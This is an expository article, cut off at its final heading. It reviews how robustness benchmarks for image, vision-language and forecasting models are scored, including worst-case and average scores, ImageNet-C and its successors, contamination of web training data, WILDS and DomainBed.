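The average and the worst case can favour different models. On a dataset of traffic on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, these were the errors of two forecasting models (lower is better):

| Model | Intact readings | Average over eight faults | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.587 | 0.759 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.728 |

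PatchTST is ahead on intact readings and on the average, but its error rises by 68% under its worst fault, and ModernTCN overtakes it. The leader changed on only one of the four datasets when Windmann and colleagues ranked models by their average ratio instead of their largest. The reference model mattered even less, since dividing by a simple forecaster's errors before averaging gave the same leader as averaging the raw errors on all four datasets.

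*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a similar report on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It applies 42 corruptions at three strengths each and seven simple changes, such as turning the picture upside down, which makes 133 settings. It tests 11 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench, which relies heavily on the pictures, and MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning. For each model, it reports the largest drop in accuracy across all settings, and the mean drop after dividing each drop by the accuracy that the model gains from seeing the picture at all.

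In the main comparison of nine models on MMBench, Molmo2-8B had the third-best mean, losing 4.4% of the benefit of the picture, but the largest worst-case drop, from 88.4% accuracy to about 54%. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B's mean loss was −6.8%, so damaging the pictures seemed to help it slightly on average. In its worst setting, however, its accuracy fell 7.4 points from only 31.5% on undamaged pictures, slightly more than the 7.1 points it lost when the pictures were removed altogether.

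The strength of a corruption poorly predicted how much it lowered accuracy. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points on average. For the Qwen models, it lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, while strong glass blur lowered it by only 4.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, more than all but three of the 42 corruptions at full strength. Averaging over severities would have obscured the glass blur result, and testing only severe corruptions would have missed it.

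### The case for averages

A maximum can depend on a single entry in the list. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) notes that removing the worst test example will probably change a worst-case measure, although a mean also depends on how one draws the examples. On MMBench, every model in *VLM-RobustBench* had the same worst setting, a resampling operation called "upsample" at full strength, which the designers could reasonably have left out.

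In the published figures, Qwen3-VL-4B has the smallest worst-case drop of the nine models with the full list, at 26.3 points. Without that one setting, its worst-case drop is 25.8 points, the third largest, while Gemma-3-12B goes from the third-largest drop to the second-smallest. The ranking by mean does not change.

Sampling error adds to the difficulty. Saxena and colleagues used 869 MMBench questions, so an accuracy of around 55% has a margin of error of about three points. The three largest worst-case drops were 33.9, 33.1 and 32.1 points, too close to rank with confidence. A maximum also tends to pick out a setting whose score was lowered by chance, whereas chance errors partly cancel in a mean.

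Training can also add noise. Windmann and colleagues trained their models three times from different random starting points. On air-quality data from Beijing, PatchTST's worst ratio was 1.38 in the first run, 3.46 in the second and 1.35 in the third, while its error on clean data hardly changed. If the ratio for only one fault had changed, an average over eight faults would have changed by an eighth as much.

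That stability is useful for comparing training methods, but the 3.46 reflects a real weakness in the second model, which forecast badly when a sensor reading spiked. Windmann and colleagues looked at 14 versions of PatchTST from that run with nearly the same clean error. Four were most vulnerable to spikes, with an average worst ratio of 2.39, and the other ten averaged 1.33. A company about to install one of these models would want to know which kind it had. Such large swings were unusual. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the three runs differed by less than 0.12.

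A maximum over a list is also much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) explains that a good guarantee frees users from working out which inputs matter most in their application. For example, a sorting routine with a guaranteed running time is safe to use on any list. The largest of 133 measured drops gives this assurance only to users whose pictures have those 133 kinds of damage, and even then each drop is an average over hundreds of questions.

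### Between the mean and the maximum

One compromise is to count bad results. Saxena and colleagues also report the number of settings, out of 133, in which a model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On MMBench the count was six for Molmo2-8B and 13 for InternVL3.5-4B, although Molmo2-8B's largest drop was bigger. The count depends less on any one setting than the maximum does, but a loss of 9 points and a loss of 34 add the same amount to it.

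Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale instead. They raise each loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) to a power q, take the mean, and then take the qth root:

(mean of lossᵠ)^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As q grows, large losses dominate and the result approaches the maximum. For the classifier that fails in fog, whose highest error rate is 92%, the result is 50.0 at q = 1, 51.2 at q = 2, 70.3 at q = 10 and 89.5 at q = 100. For the classifier with 50% error everywhere, it is 50 at every q.

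Rice and colleagues used the scale for small changes to pixels. Random sampling works at q = 1 but fails at high q, as it does in any search for a worst case. Their method starts with random changes and gradually steers the sampling towards more harmful ones. On CIFAR-10 they compared standard training, training on randomly altered images and adversarial training:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst loss found by an attack |
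|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Adversarial training has the worst mean and by far the best maximum. It overtakes standard training by q = 10 and is the best of the three methods by q = 100. A benchmark that reported only the mean would rank the methods in almost the reverse order of one that reported only the maximum.

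Choosing q is difficult. Robey and colleagues object that the value of q has no clear relationship to what the resulting classifier can withstand. Their tolerance ρ, the share of changes to an image that a classifier is allowed to get wrong, is easier to interpret. They also prove that learning to this standard takes no more training examples than ordinary learning, whereas learning against the worst case can take arbitrarily many.

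A score that tolerates some failures doesn't measure how bad those failures are. Suppose a benchmark with 15 corruptions discarded each model's worst result and reported its highest remaining error. The classifier that fails in fog would score 47 and beat the one that scores 50, even if it got every foggy picture wrong.

Both proposals also need a probability for each possible change. Researchers usually treat all small pixel changes as equally likely, which is convenient and hard to dispute. For fog, frost and pixelation, somebody would have to find out how often each occurs, which the equal weights in the mCE had made unnecessary.

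## Do gains on known corruptions carry over to new ones?

A score covers only the corruptions on its list, however they are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to stand in for changes that nobody thinks to test. A falling mCE therefore indicates progress toward that goal only if the gains carry over to other corruptions. Researchers have checked this with new synthetic corruptions, real photographs and longer tests. In most cases the gains shrank, and in some they turned into losses.

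### Training on look-alikes

AugMix does not use the test corruptions in training, but it blends altered copies of an image, some shifted sideways, and the result can look a lot like a photograph from a moving camera. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated how much such resemblances matter in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained each network with a single kind of edit and tested it on motion blur, which none had seen. Geometric edits such as sideways shifts clearly reduced the error, while colour edits did not help.

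To study this more generally, they needed a measure of how closely a training edit resembles a test corruption. They used a network that had trained without special edits. Its last hidden layer turns each picture x into a list of numbers, f̂(x), that describes the picture. The measurement has four steps:

1. Apply an edit t to 100 pictures and record how far each description moves, f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x).
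2. Average these movements. The result, f(t), describes the edit and not any particular picture.
3. Do the same for the corruption, averaging over 100 random versions of it.
4. Draw 100,000 random edits from a training method and find the one closest to the corruption.

The distance found in the last step is the minimal sample distance:

MSD = min over sampled edits a of ‖ f(a) − mean f(c) ‖

Taking the minimum makes sense because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. The distance between the average training edit and impulse noise grew steadily over the same range, so it would have predicted the error poorly.

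For the main experiment they took nine simple edits from AugMix, five geometric and four of colour. Including or excluding each edit gives 2⁹ = 512 training schemes. They measured each scheme's distance from each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and the error on that corruption of a network trained with the scheme. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. A correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the schemes from closest to farthest also ordered them from lowest error to highest. Brightness was one of the exceptions, possibly because it varies so much among ordinary pictures that the network's descriptions capture it badly.

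Schemes with more edits are more likely to include one close to any given corruption, so variety could explain part of the correlation, but not the motion-blur result, where each network had trained with only one kind of edit. Published methods also fit the pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so looks rather like noise.

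### Ten corruptions chosen to be different

If resemblance drives the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look less like those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from the originals by a related measure. The new set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, wave patterns and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the severities so that a network with standard training would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they chose the ten before looking at results for any special training method.

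These are error rates for ResNet-50, without the AlexNet weighting. The last column is a method's improvement over standard training on the new set, divided by its improvement on the old set.

| Training method | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
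| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method lost ground, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C and four points apart on the new set. AutoAugment, a mixture of ordinary edits that a search program tuned for clean accuracy, had the smallest gain and kept the largest share of it. The best method on the old list was still the best on the new one, so ImageNet-C had not sent researchers in the wrong direction, though it had overstated how far they had got. (The shares are approximate for adversarial noise training and the two DeepAugment rows, because those networks came from other groups with different training settings.)

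The remaining gains also depend on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten, the error would be 57.4% for standard training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise, but by only about two points on "inverse sparkles".

To check whether the new set is simply harder in some way that standard training doesn't reveal, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from network design or extra data. Three had lower error rates on the new set than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had error rates at most about one point higher.

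As a remedy, they propose treating corruption robustness as a second learning problem, with the edits as training examples and the corruptions as test examples. ImageNet-C then has a test set of 15, and researchers had been tuning methods against it with no separate final test. The four spare corruptions don't work as a final test because they look too much like the main 15. This also weakens the *BIRD* experiment, which tested its student models on those spares.

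### Corruptions the list doesn't cover

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, compared corruptions with one another. They wanted to know whether training on one corruption also helps with a second. For each network they computed a robustness score R, its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For corruptions 1 and 2, they trained one network with each corruption and a standard network with neither. The benefit that carries over from corruption 1 to corruption 2 is

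(R of network 1 on corruption 2 − R of the standard network on corruption 2) / (R of network 2 on corruption 2 − R of the standard network on corruption 2)

Suppose a standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy in fog, a network trained on fog keeps 90%, and one trained on frost keeps 65%. On foggy pictures, frost training then provides half the benefit of fog training, 25 points instead of 50. Suppose also that fog training provides 30% of the benefit of frost training on frosty pictures. The overlapping score is the average of these two ratios, here 0.4, or zero if the average is negative.

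In ImageNet-C, noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap heavily, probably because they all damage fine texture. Eight of the 15 corruptions are noises, blurs or pixelation, so one improvement in handling damaged texture counts many times in the mCE. DeepAugment lowered the average corruption error by 22 points on those eight and by ten on the other seven. Adversarial noise training lowered it by 21 and five points, respectively.

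Laugros and colleagues also looked for corruptions with no overlap and found two. "Border" paints a strip of a single shade around the edge of the picture, and "obstruction" covers a randomly placed square. Ordinary objects can also hide part of a picture, such as a lamp post in front of a school bus. The table gives corruption errors for both, next to Mintun and colleagues' plain error rates on the checkerboard.

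| Training method | Border | Obstruction | Checkerboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53 | 63 | 49.4 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 | 46.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 56 | 69 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial noise training | 58 | 71 | 56.9 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 | 53.9 |

Three of the four special methods do worse than standard training in every column. The two groups worked separately and used different corruptions, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. A developer who replaced standard training with DeepAugment because of its mCE would get a classifier that handles noise better but partly blocked objects worse.

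### Synthetic damage and real photographs

Software generates all of these corruptions, and in 2020 researchers disagreed about whether progress on them carried over to unmodified photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The conditions included seven natural shifts, among them ImageNetV2 (the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built), objects in unusual positions, and neighbouring video frames.

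A more accurate model tends to do better on all such tests, whether or not anyone designed it to be robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, through the results of 78 models with standard training. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted photographs, acc₂, from its accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₁. Effective robustness is whatever accuracy the model has beyond the prediction:

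ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If the curve predicts 68% for the first model and 80% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4, although the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs.

A method can also put a model above the curve by making it less accurate on everything, as long as its ordinary accuracy falls more. To detect this, Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when the method is added to a given model. On one set of video frames, for example, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

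Taori and colleagues then checked whether effective robustness to synthetic changes correlates with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Hardly any special method helped on ImageNetV2. Training on much more data sometimes helped, by up to about two points, but one network trained on 300 million pictures ended slightly below the curve.

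*The Many Faces of Robustness* set out to rebut the claim that synthetic and natural robustness are separate things. Its authors collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr that were blurry to begin with, and compared error rates on them with average error rates on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs:

| ResNet-50 with | Synthetic blur (%) | Real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65 | 58.7 |
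| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

The two columns rank the methods almost identically, so the synthetic blurs were a fair guide to which methods help. They were a poor guide to how much. The best method gained 20 points on synthetic blur and seven on real blur. (With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of about three points, so the order of AugMix and DeepAugment means nothing.)

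The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on these images from 63.9% to 53.2% while leaving the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes almost unchanged, so it provided effective robustness to a shift that wasn't a synthetic corruption. Taori and colleagues measured the method's effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 11.2 points, so the two sides largely agree on the measurements.

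They disagree about what the measurements represent. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains transfer when the real change resembles one of the synthetic corruptions, which fits both sets of results. Real blur resembles synthetic blur, but ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that differ from the original ones in subtle aspects of how they were selected, so there is no corruption for noise training to address. If this explanation is right, a better mCE is evidence that a model will handle similar damage in real photographs, but little evidence of how it will handle new photographs in general. Even for similar damage, the one direct comparison found a real gain about a third the size of the synthetic one.

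*The Many Faces of Robustness* calls its findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given another of its experiments. Classifiers trained to recognise types of business from Street View pictures of North American shopfronts did much worse on French ones, where the error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it.

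### Household objects around the world

Geography was also a problem for models that did much better on the standard tests. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on two collections of household object photographs, DollarStreet (38,000 pictures from 54 countries) and GeoDE (61,000 from six world regions).

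For each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet, models gained an average of 1.44 points on three well-known robustness benchmarks (sketches, the renditions of ImageNet-R, and objects in unusual positions) and 0.53 points on DollarStreet. Progress on the three benchmarks was about 2.7 times as fast. The comparison did not include ImageNet-C, so it is evidence about robustness benchmarks in general more than about corruption scores.

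Richards and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between pictures from Europe and pictures from Africa. On DollarStreet, the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Some of that growth is to be expected, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. On GeoDE, better benchmark scores didn't predict a wider or a narrower gap. Still, neither collection shows the gap closing as models improved, and the best CLIP model had a difference of 17 points between regions on DollarStreet. (CLIP is an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions.)

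Of five generic robustness training methods, only AugMix narrowed the gap on both collections, by about one point on DollarStreet and two on GeoDE. The other four narrowed one gap and widened the other. Retraining just the last layer of a network on DollarStreet pictures reduced the gap on DollarStreet from 17.1 points to 5.5, as expected when the training pictures come from the same source. It also reduced the gap on GeoDE from 4.9 points to 1.6, so representative data carried over to a new collection better than generic robustness training did.

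### The same corruptions for longer

A gain on known corruptions can also disappear when only the length of the test changes. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting a trained network to the unlabelled pictures it receives in use. Tent, a popular method, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. On ImageNet-C, researchers usually restarted from the original network for each corruption and severity, which wouldn't happen in a camera in continuous use. Some later studies instead ran through all 15 corruptions in one sequence of 750,000 pictures.

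Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built sequences ten times as long. Each picture has two ImageNet-C corruptions, one fading as the other grows stronger, much as fog might turn to rain. They evaluated 463 million corrupted pictures to find combinations of equal difficulty, so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would keep a steady accuracy throughout. A fall in accuracy is then due to the adaptation and not to harder pictures. These are average accuracies for ResNet-50, using the medium-difficulty version of the long test:

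| Method | 750,000 pictures (%) | 7.5 million pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA looked like the best existing method on the shorter test but was close to useless on the longer one. CoTTA also ended up worse than no adaptation, despite its built-in safeguard against collapse. EATA, which penalises the network for drifting far from its original state, avoided collapse with ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, it beat no adaptation on the short test (44.4% against 40.1%) but did worse on the long one (38.5% against 42.0%).

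RDumb, the baseline that Press and colleagues proposed, adapts much as ETA does but resets to the original network after every 1,000 updates. It beat all the other methods on both tests. The shorter test had favored fast adaptation and ended before its drawbacks appeared. Later work has used the long test, including *RDumb++* (2026), which looks for collapse on the medium version but with sequences of one million pictures instead of 7.5 million.

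### Have the models already seen the test?

So far, "new" has meant new to a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's collectors asked for photographs only, so drawings were new to such a network. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web may have seen drawings, blur and fog many times. In 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness* reported that training on a billion Instagram pictures cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram is full of artwork, so the paper left open whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network at all.

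The most obvious worry is that the training data contains the test pictures themselves. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for this. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a benchmark of sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. They removed every LAION picture that was closer to a test picture than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP. Its scores fell only slightly, which seemed to show that CLIP does generalise.

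The next year, a largely overlapping team disputed that reading (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). Removing near-copies of one sketch of a dog leaves millions of other sketches in the training set, so the model still learns what sketches look like. They call this domain contamination, as opposed to the sample contamination of the earlier study. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's cleaned data were still renditions, such as sketches.

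To remove the whole category, they labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used most of the labels to train programs that separate photographs from renditions. They assembled 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs, trained CLIP on them, and compared it with CLIP models trained on mixed sets of the same size. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the benchmarks.

| Training set (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
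|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. Much of its apparent generalisation to a new style was therefore familiarity with that style. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests that adding more data alone doesn't prevent the loss, although leading models now train on far more.

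The first column shows that leaving out renditions did not lower accuracy on photographs. The photographs-only model also kept CLIP's effective robustness on shifts such as ImageNetV2 and objects in unusual positions, so drawings were not the source of CLIP's advantage on those shifts. The experiment doesn't show whether the web photographs also included objects in those unusual positions.

*LAION-C* makes a similar case against ImageNet-C, with less direct evidence. A search of the web collection for noise, blur, weather and digital damage easily turned up pictures resembling ImageNet-C's. On a statistical measure of the distance between sets of pictures, ImageNet-C is about 40 from the web collection and LAION-C is about 70. Models also do worse on LAION-C, but a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Nobody has run a retraining experiment like the one on renditions, in which CLIP would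 learn from pictures without blur or JPEG damage. Prior exposure is a likely explanation of recent ImageNet-C scores, but without that experiment nobody knows how much of the improvement it accounts for.

The designers invented distortions too odd to be common on the web. One makes a mosaic by replacing tiles of the original picture with small pictures of matching colours. The others cover the picture with stickers or geometric shapes, break it into bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways like a faulty screen, or brighten and darken alternate squares. Each distortion comes in five strengths. The set's roughly 131,000 pictures fall into 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and tools, which make it practical to test people as well.

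The designers tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category. The participants completed 11,400 trials in total. On the mosaic, the vertical lines and the shifted strips, the best model and the best person did about equally well, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. With the stickers, the shapes and the altered brightness, the best model was far ahead. A few years earlier, people had beaten the best models by a wide margin on distorted pictures.

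Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people slightly favors the models, because the top score in a larger group tends to be higher by luck alone, but that can't explain the large differences. If the distortions are new to the models, these results are the strongest evidence so far that web training produces some general ability to cope with unfamiliar damage. The models apparently do it differently from people. Models and people scored between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 means they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. The designers suspect that models use background details that people ignore.

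A high score from a web-trained model can thus reflect either exposure or generalisation. The difference matters to someone who is relying on 15 listed corruptions to predict behaviour under an unlisted one, but not to someone who just needs a classifier that works in fog. Exposure also doesn't guarantee success on the listed corruptions, as Saxena and colleagues' results with mild glass blur show.

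*LAION-C* can easily lose its novelty in the same way. When its designers trained one large model on pictures with the six distortions, the model's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines. They did this to show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to recognise the object, and they ask others not to train on the set. But the pictures are public, so a future model's training data could include them by accident.

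## What do collections of real-world shifts measure?

Many failures after release have causes that no distortion program imitates, such as a second hospital staining its tissue slides differently or an ecologist moving a camera to a site with taller grass. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets of such shifts, assembled with help from specialists who had encountered them in medicine, ecology and other fields. Every item in WILDS belongs to a domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Some datasets test a model on domains missing from its training data. Others test it on groups that were present but often rare, or do both.

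### How a dataset got into WILDS

Koh and colleagues set three conditions. The shift had to substantially lower the scores of ordinary models. The scoring rule and the split between training and test data had to match a real use. The training data had to come from several labelled domains, so that a method had a chance to learn what changes between them.

WILDS includes only shifts that lower models' scores. Koh and colleagues also looked at other real shifts, including street scenes from different places and several ways of splitting Amazon and Yelp reviews, but left them out because they didn't lower scores much. WILDS is therefore good evidence that real shifts can seriously hurt performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

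Koh and colleagues also left out a dataset of police stops in New York. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others, but training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. Koh and colleagues therefore attributed the gaps to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing, rather than to a distribution shift. A low score for one group can thus have causes that no robustness method will fix.

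A model may also score low in a new place only because the data there is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and individual heads are hard to pick out in a dense field regardless of where the model was trained. For four of the ten datasets, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some data from the test domains, and compared the two models on the same test data. For the others, they used easier comparisons, such as testing on new pictures from the training domains.

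One of the ten, iWildCam, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when they sense heat or motion. The model has to identify the animal, out of 182 species, in pictures from cameras not used in training. Cameras differ in angle, lighting and vegetation, and in which animals walk past. The score is macro F1, the unweighted average of every species' F1 score, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. A species' F1 combines the share of its photographs that the model identifies correctly with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because rare and endangered species matter most to the people who run the cameras. Models trained the standard way scored 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from other cameras.

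Camelyon17 consists of 455,954 small patches cut from images of lymph nodes at five hospitals. The model must decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Half of the test patches do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 93.2% at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% at a new one, whose images probably differ mostly in their staining.

### What the ten scores average

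In the table, the "familiar" column gives the comparison score that Koh and colleagues used for each dataset, and the "shifted" column gives the official score. Both scores are for standard training.

| Dataset | What changes | Official score | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera | Average over species (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
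| RxRx1 (cell images) | Laboratory batch | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | Molecular structure | Average precision over 128 lab tests | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Country | Average accuracy over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Py150 (code completion) | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
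| FMoW (satellite images) | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | Country | Lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon (star ratings) | Reviewer | 10th percentile of reviewers' accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |

Six of the ten official scores are averages of some kind. Three report the worst group, and Amazon's is a low percentile.

The choice matters most in CivilComments, where the model labels online comments as toxic or not. Its average accuracy is 92.2% over the whole test set, but only 56.0% on the worst of 16 groups. Each group contains either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. On the worst group, the model did only slightly better than a coin toss, which can't be seen from the average.

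Worst-group accuracy is closer to a worst-case measure than mCE is, but it covers only the groups that somebody thought to list, and each group's score is still an average. The score for Amazon reviews is the 10th-percentile accuracy across reviewers. A tenth of reviewers get less than 53.8% accuracy, and the model could fail some of them completely without changing the score.

Koh and colleagues tried three other training methods. CORAL makes the network's internal descriptions of pictures statistically similar across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Group DRO gives extra weight to the domain with the largest loss. Standard training had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. On iWildCam, CORAL scored slightly higher than standard training (32.8 against 31.0), but IRM scored only 15.1. Group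 DRO clearly helped on CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The worst group in that dataset is a minority in the training data, so the method can give it more weight. It can't do this for a hospital that isn't in the training data.

Koh and colleagues also opened a public leaderboard for training methods and network designs. By 2025, WILDS and DomainBed were the two main collections on which researchers measured progress in this area, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites studies from 2020 to 2023 suggesting that no special method consistently beats standard training on either collection, a result that first appeared on DomainBed.

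### DomainBed and the strength of standard training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complained that new methods appeared every year and that each came with its own choice of datasets, network and tuning. They wrote DomainBed, a program that runs every method on seven image datasets under the same conditions. One of these is PACS, which has pictures of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The procedure is as follows:

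1. Hide one domain, such as cartoons, and train on the other three.
2. Train 20 versions with randomly chosen settings, and pick one by a fixed rule.
3. Measure the chosen version's accuracy on the hidden domain.
4. Do the same with each of the other domains hidden, and average the results.
5. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

On PACS, standard training scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, for an average of 85.7%. A method's final score averages such results over all seven datasets. The full study required training 45,900 networks.

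Step 2 had been a weak point of earlier work. The hidden domain stands for conditions that nobody has seen, so nobody may tune on it, but many papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and they compared three rules. The first picks the version that does best on spare data from the training domains. The second hides each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the hidden ones. The third uses data from the test domain itself, which they did not consider a valid way to benchmark but reported for comparison. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, for standard training and four of the eight special methods. (MMD is a relative of CORAL.)

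| Method | Spare training-domain data (%) | Hidden training domains (%) | Test-domain data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat standard training by more than one point under any selection rule. Changing the selection rule alone moved standard training's score by five points, more than any difference between methods in the table. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test domain but competing methods on spare training data could therefore report a gain that came entirely from the difference in tuning.

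Standard training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. It scored 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects. They credited a larger network, more varied training pictures and careful tuning, and noted that other methods might benefit from the same changes. When they applied these changes to eight other methods, those methods performed about as well as standard training.

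This is the strongest case of a benchmark correcting a field's claims of progress. Researchers had reported steady gains over earlier methods, but a fair comparison showed that much of the improvement was possible without any of those methods. The conference version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, published the next year, extended the comparison to fourteen methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. It makes the same kind of comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, testing nine methods with the same networks, data splits and selection rules.

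### Objections to the protocol

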